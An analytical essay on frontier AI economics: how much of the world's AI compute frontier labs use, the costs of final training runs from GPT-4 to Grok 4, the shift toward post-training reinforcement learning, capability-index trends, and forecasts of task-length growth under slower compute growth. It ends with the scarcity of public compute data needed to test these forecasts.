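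Better training text may matter more than better algorithms. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han ran small experiments comparing the models and training text of 2019 with those of 2025. On a naive reading of the results, which they warn against, most of the progress came from collecting and filtering text. Studies that measure loss on a fixed body of text can miss gains from better text.

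Forecasts such as Cotra's depend heavily on which estimate is used. In the earlier example, closing a gap of six orders of magnitude took eight years if methods improved by a factor of 3 a year. It would take ten years at a factor of 2.1 and just under six years at a factor of 6. If the best algorithms help only in ever larger training runs, a cut in spending would also slow algorithmic progress and lengthen the wait further.

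## What the money bought in frontier models

Scaling laws predict how much a larger training run improves a model, but only a small part of the money spent on AI goes into the runs that produce finished models. The leading developers use less than half of the world's AI chips, and they use most of those for experiments and for serving customers.

### How little of the spending reaches a training run

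Chip makers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If new chips take three months to install, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running by then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of this computing power each of the five largest frontier developers used. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million.

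| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

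Together they used about 38%. If installation took six months, fewer chips would have been running, and the share would be about 50%. Much of the rest goes to recommending posts and advertisements, serving Google's cloud customers, or running smaller developers' models. Meta, for example, may use its chips to decide what people see on Instagram.

OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released, including GPT-4.5. According to leaked investor documents, its costs that year included $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the research and development total to $5 billion.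 If the cost was spread over four years, the total would be larger and the final runs' share of it smaller.

The other 90% paid for experiments at various scales, the generation of training text, and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar split at two Chinese developers that had just published their accounts. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share may be higher because a company behind the frontier can copy what works and skip some experiments. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

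In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers. If all five developers did the same and spent a tenth of their research compute on final runs, those runs would take

0.38 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 2%

of the world's AI compute. Anthropic puts at least two-thirds of its compute into training and research. Using two-thirds for everybody, and a fifth for final runs, raises the answer to only 5%. Total capital spending is therefore a very poor guide to training spending, even before subtracting the warehouses. It can double while the largest training run stays the same size.

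### What one run was supposed to cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run cost only $40 million. The $40 million covers electricity and the value the hardware lost while OpenAI was using it. AI hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips come out, so using a new $800 million system for three months would cost about $62 million. GPT-4's training run cost less because its chips had already lost value. Pricing the paper's training runs at cloud rental rates gives costs about twice as high on average.

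Salaries and experiments add to the cost of the final training run. For the four models that Cottier's team studied most closely, development as a whole used 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, and research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost, including their equity.

The cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. If that continued, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Part of the growth came from using the same machines for longer. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading supercomputers grew by a factor of only 1.9 a year, while training runs became 1.4 times as long each year. They also attribute the difference to rising staff costs, but the factor of 2.4 excludes staff. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely,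 because a developer that trains for too long finishes with outdated methods. Epoch AI calculates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

Dario Amodei expected costs to rise much faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten* reports that he said in 2024 that current models cost about $100 million to train, that those in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that costs would reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. ITPro reported that in another interview he expected costs of $10 billion and $100 billion over "2025, 2026, maybe 2027".

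The most expensive run with a public estimate is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at $490 million, for 246 million hours of H100 use and 310 GWh of electricity. That is about $2 an hour, roughly what it costs to rent an H100, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4's rental cost of about $80 million rather than the $40 million:

trend from $40 million, growing 2.4 times a year: $310 million by July 2025

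trend from $80 million, growing 2.5 times a year: $680 million by July 2025

Grok 4 cost 1.6 times the first figure and 0.7 times the second, so it was somewhat above or below the trend, depending on which figure is used. A year later, the highest training cost had hardly risen. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, compared with 18 times if costs had followed the trend.

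Amodei's estimate of $1 billion for the models in training in 2024 was too high by a factor of about two, which was within the margin of error he had allowed. His forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion is at least ten times the largest known figure. A secret run of that size is very unlikely in 2025, when OpenAI spent about $9 billion on all its research compute. It is more plausible in 2026, because Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. But if two-thirds of that goes to training and research, a $10 billion run would take Anthropic's entire training and research spending for more than four months.

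His forecast looks much more accurate if it is read as being about clusters. In a later interview reported by Data Center Dynamics, he said that developers were operating at a scale of about $1 billion, would go above $10 billion in 2026 and would want to build $100 billion clusters by 2027. Colossus 2 had cost about $36 billion by the summer of 2026, well above his $10 billion, but his $100 billion forecast is probably a year or more early. He moved between models and clusters in the same answer, and the distinction matters because $10 billion is about 20 times the cost of the largest known training run but less than a third of the cost of Colossus 2.

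### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

| Model | Released | Training compute | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million, or about $80 million at rental prices |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About ten times GPT-4's | About $400 million at rental prices |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $490 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5's | No reliable estimate |

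The cost of GPT-4.5 is a rough estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per H100 per hour. The middle of each range gives a total of just under $400 million, while the low ends give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion.

OpenAI wanted to train GPT-4.5 with ten times GPT-4's compute, but no single cluster was big enough. Lockwood reports in *GPT 4.5* that OpenAI's chief system architect said the company had to train across several clusters. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for its cheaper model, GPT-4o, for each word customers sent, and 10 times as much for each word the model wrote.

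GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI saw it as a "big disaster" that the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. The press ran headlines announcing that scaling was dead. GPT-5 seemed to confirm them when it came out six months after GPT-4.5, with better results and probably less training compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had used far more compute than the one before.

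In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow thinks the headlines were wrong. Meta released eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, so their methods were nearly the same and most of the difference in their performance came from compute. Extending the trend in their benchmark scores gives the scores that a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute should reach, and GPT-4.5 did at least that well.

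This is good evidence that larger training runs still improved models, but the Llama line is a low standard for GPT-4.5 because it holds methods fixed, and OpenAI had two more years of research to draw on. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, GPT-4.5 should have performed like a model with about 90 times GPT-4's compute. A model that only matched the line would be missing most of that gain. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI's models gain as much from compute as Meta's do.

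Even if GPT-4.5 was exactly on trend, OpenAI could regret paying for it, because by then there was a cheaper way to get the same improvement.

### The cheaper way

Developers first train a model to predict text, which they call pre-training, and all later training is post-training. Until 2024 most developers put about 100 times as much compute into pre-training as into post-training. Then they found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could teach a model to reason at length before answering. The model attempts each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct attempts.

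Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that tripling post-training compute in this way helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. It also estimates that a developer could cut pre-training by a factor of about ten and get the same performance:

old method: $200 million pre-training + $2 million post-training = $202 million

new method: $20 million pre-training + $2 million post-training = $22 million

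These round numbers are illustrative, and Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and practice problems than it had, at a time when Anthropic was beating it at coding.

Post-training was a bargain because developers had spent so little on it. If pre-training costs $200 million, raising post-training spending from $2 million to $20 million adds 9% to the total. Another tenfold increase, to $200 million, adds 82%, and a third makes the total 5.5 times as large. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much computing on post-training for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers multiply post-training compute by ten every four months.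 At that rate, post-training spending would rise from 1% of pre-training spending to equal it in eight months.

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that this pace could last little more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out a year later. The compute forecast is probably right, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it without a figure for the model's training compute.

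The new method also moved some of the cost from training to use. A model that reasons for thousands of words before answering needs more computing for each question. A developer can raise its scores without further training by letting it reason for longer. The training budget is therefore a shrinking share of what it costs to reach a given score.

GPT-5 was not necessarily cheaper to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and that total includes the experiments that made the smaller run possible. People who cite GPT-5 as proof that AI no longer needs huge budgets are counting only the final run.

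### The capabilities index and the compute behind it

Any single benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once they get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models that took different tests. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of 8. In Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress has stayed at the higher speed without accelerating again.

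Larger training runs don't explain the acceleration well. The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, but the largest models weren't usually the best ones. The index sped up in the two and a half years after GPT-4, when most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most 55% a year.

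Other uses of compute grew much faster. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so it could run far more experiments, do more reinforcement learning and let its models reason for longer. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 the world's largest data centre could have done more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Lee expects the largest site at the end of 2027 to be capable of over 225 a month.

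It is possible to put a crude price on a point of the index. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research, as in 2025, and the index rises by 15 points a year, then OpenAI's research compute per point comes to

2024: $5 billion / 15 ≈ $330 million

2025: $9 billion / 15 = $600 million

2026: $25 billion / 15 ≈ $1.7 billion

This sets one company's spending against a record that several companies have held, so only the direction means much.

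Frontier models have gained about 15 points a year since 2024, with no sign of the gain shrinking, but the cost of each point rose about fivefold in two years. An optimist can cite the steady gain and a sceptic the rising cost. A scaling law predicts steady gains from spending that multiplies every year, so this pattern can't show which of them is right about whether AGI will come soon.

They disagree instead about whether a one-point gain will be worth more to customers at 180 than it was at 130, and about how long spending can keep multiplying. The index can't settle the first question, because its points measure performance on benchmarks and nobody has shown that equal gains are equally useful.

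OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they can grow only as fast as the supply. For the supply itself to quadruple every year, capital spending on AI would have to more than double annually from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

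### Cheaper for the same ability, dearer for the best

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier, so people could run a model at home that was about as good as the previous year's best.

Running models is also getting more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much work.

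The best available answer can become more expensive even as the price per word falls. If that price falls to a third in a year, but the new model writes ten times as many words to solve a problem, each problem costs 3.3 times as much. Running a benchmark on a model that reasons at length can likewise cost far more than running it on last year's model. A record score may reflect a larger budget for each question as well as a better model, so a chart of record scores over several years partly measures how much the testers were willing to spend.

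Falling prices help AI users more than they help the developer that paid for the frontier model. If competitors can offer the same ability for much less within a year, the developer has about a year to earn back its research spending before it needs a better model. That makes it harder to stop spending, even when each improvement costs more than the last.

### What happens to task lengths if compute slows down

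Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked how much later long tasks would come within reach if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two parts. The first makes METR's time horizon depend on effective compute, where C is training compute, A is the gain from better algorithms and F is some function:

time horizon = F(A × C)

The second says where better algorithms come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, and new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Over time this settles into a fixed relation, where E is the compute for experiments and k measures how productive they are:

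growth rate of A = k × growth rate of E

Slower growth in compute therefore does damage twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. If training and experiments also keep their shares of the budget, it follows that

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

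For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections up to 2030, as reported in the press in September 2025, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. Growth in these projections slows from about 2028. As a result, a model that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

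A slowdown delays more demanding milestones longer because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months afterwards. A milestone two doublings away in 2028 would arrive 14 months late, and one four doublings away would arrive 28 months late.

The researchers checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family are built with the same methods, so differences in horizon should come from compute. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each group, or 95% after correcting for models that Meta had trained on an inefficient amount of text. The slope of about 0.45 means that ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, within the range of 1.5 to 4 that other methods gave.

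The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on a slight levelling-off in a small dataset.

The most important reason to be careful with these dates is that the model assumes compute, rather than labour, limits progress in algorithms. That rules out an acceleration in which AI does the research itself, which is how AI 2027 reaches its early dates. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But they assumed that the workforce would grow by 60% a year. If AI can replace researchers, research labour could grow far faster, and METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up the work.

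By METR's later measurements, time horizons have doubled about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. OpenAI's computing power didn't start growing twice as fast in 2024, so if horizons depended only on the growth of compute, they shouldn't have sped up so much. The change fits better with a new method, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, that produced longer horizons with the same compute.

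OpenAI has raised its spending plans since September 2025. If it can pay for the new plans, including them in the projection would shorten the projected delays.

None of this makes the central warning wrong. Forecasters who extend the trend in task lengths to 2030 are also assuming that compute will keep growing at its recent rate, or that something else will make up for slower growth, and few of them state this assumption.

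### The missing data

The simplest way to see how training compute affects capability would be to plot one against the other for recent frontier models. Costa (2026) tried to assemble the data in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* and found that there weren't enough. His audit covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026, 27 of them closed and 35 open-weight (available for anyone to download).

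| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the audit | 27 | 35 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Almost no model has both a METR test result and an estimate of its training compute. METR mostly tests the best closed models, whose developers keep their training compute secret, while developers of open models publish enough to estimate it. None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate. Costa chose the systems himself and warns that they aren't a census, so the percentages would change with a different list. But the missing compute figures would probably still be missing, because developers haven't published them.

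Newer models have more compute, better algorithms, better training text and more time to reason, and seven models are too few to separate the effects of these changes. Figures are also more likely to be missing for newer models, because developers have become more secretive over time. The cost of the largest training run appears not to have risen since Grok 4. That may be real, or it may only reflect when developers stopped giving outsiders enough information to estimate costs.

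Costa also found problems with the capability scores. Seven models had results on both METR's first set of tasks and the set that replaced it. A model that was twice as good as another on the old set was about 2.3 times as good on the new one, so part of any change in the trend could come from the change of test. With so few models, the comparison could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. METR also produced 52 of the 71 measurements in his audit. These could all share the same error, and no other long-running programme exists to check them against.

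Because of these gaps, nobody outside the companies can say how much each tenfold increase in training compute lengthened the tasks a 2026 model can complete, or whether that return is rising or falling. Sceptics therefore can't use public data to show that training has hit diminishing returns beyond those the scaling laws predict, nor can optimists use it to show that the latest gains came from larger training runs and will continue if the runs keep growing. Whitfill and colleagues' model doesn't settle the question, because the rate of algorithmic improvement it implies, a factor of 3.5 a year, has a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

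As a remedy that doesn't need the companies' help, Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open models, whose training compute outsiders can estimate. Whitfill's team made a start by running METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does. Such tests would measure the return on compute for open models. The results would apply to the leading closed models only if their methods respond to compute in the same way.
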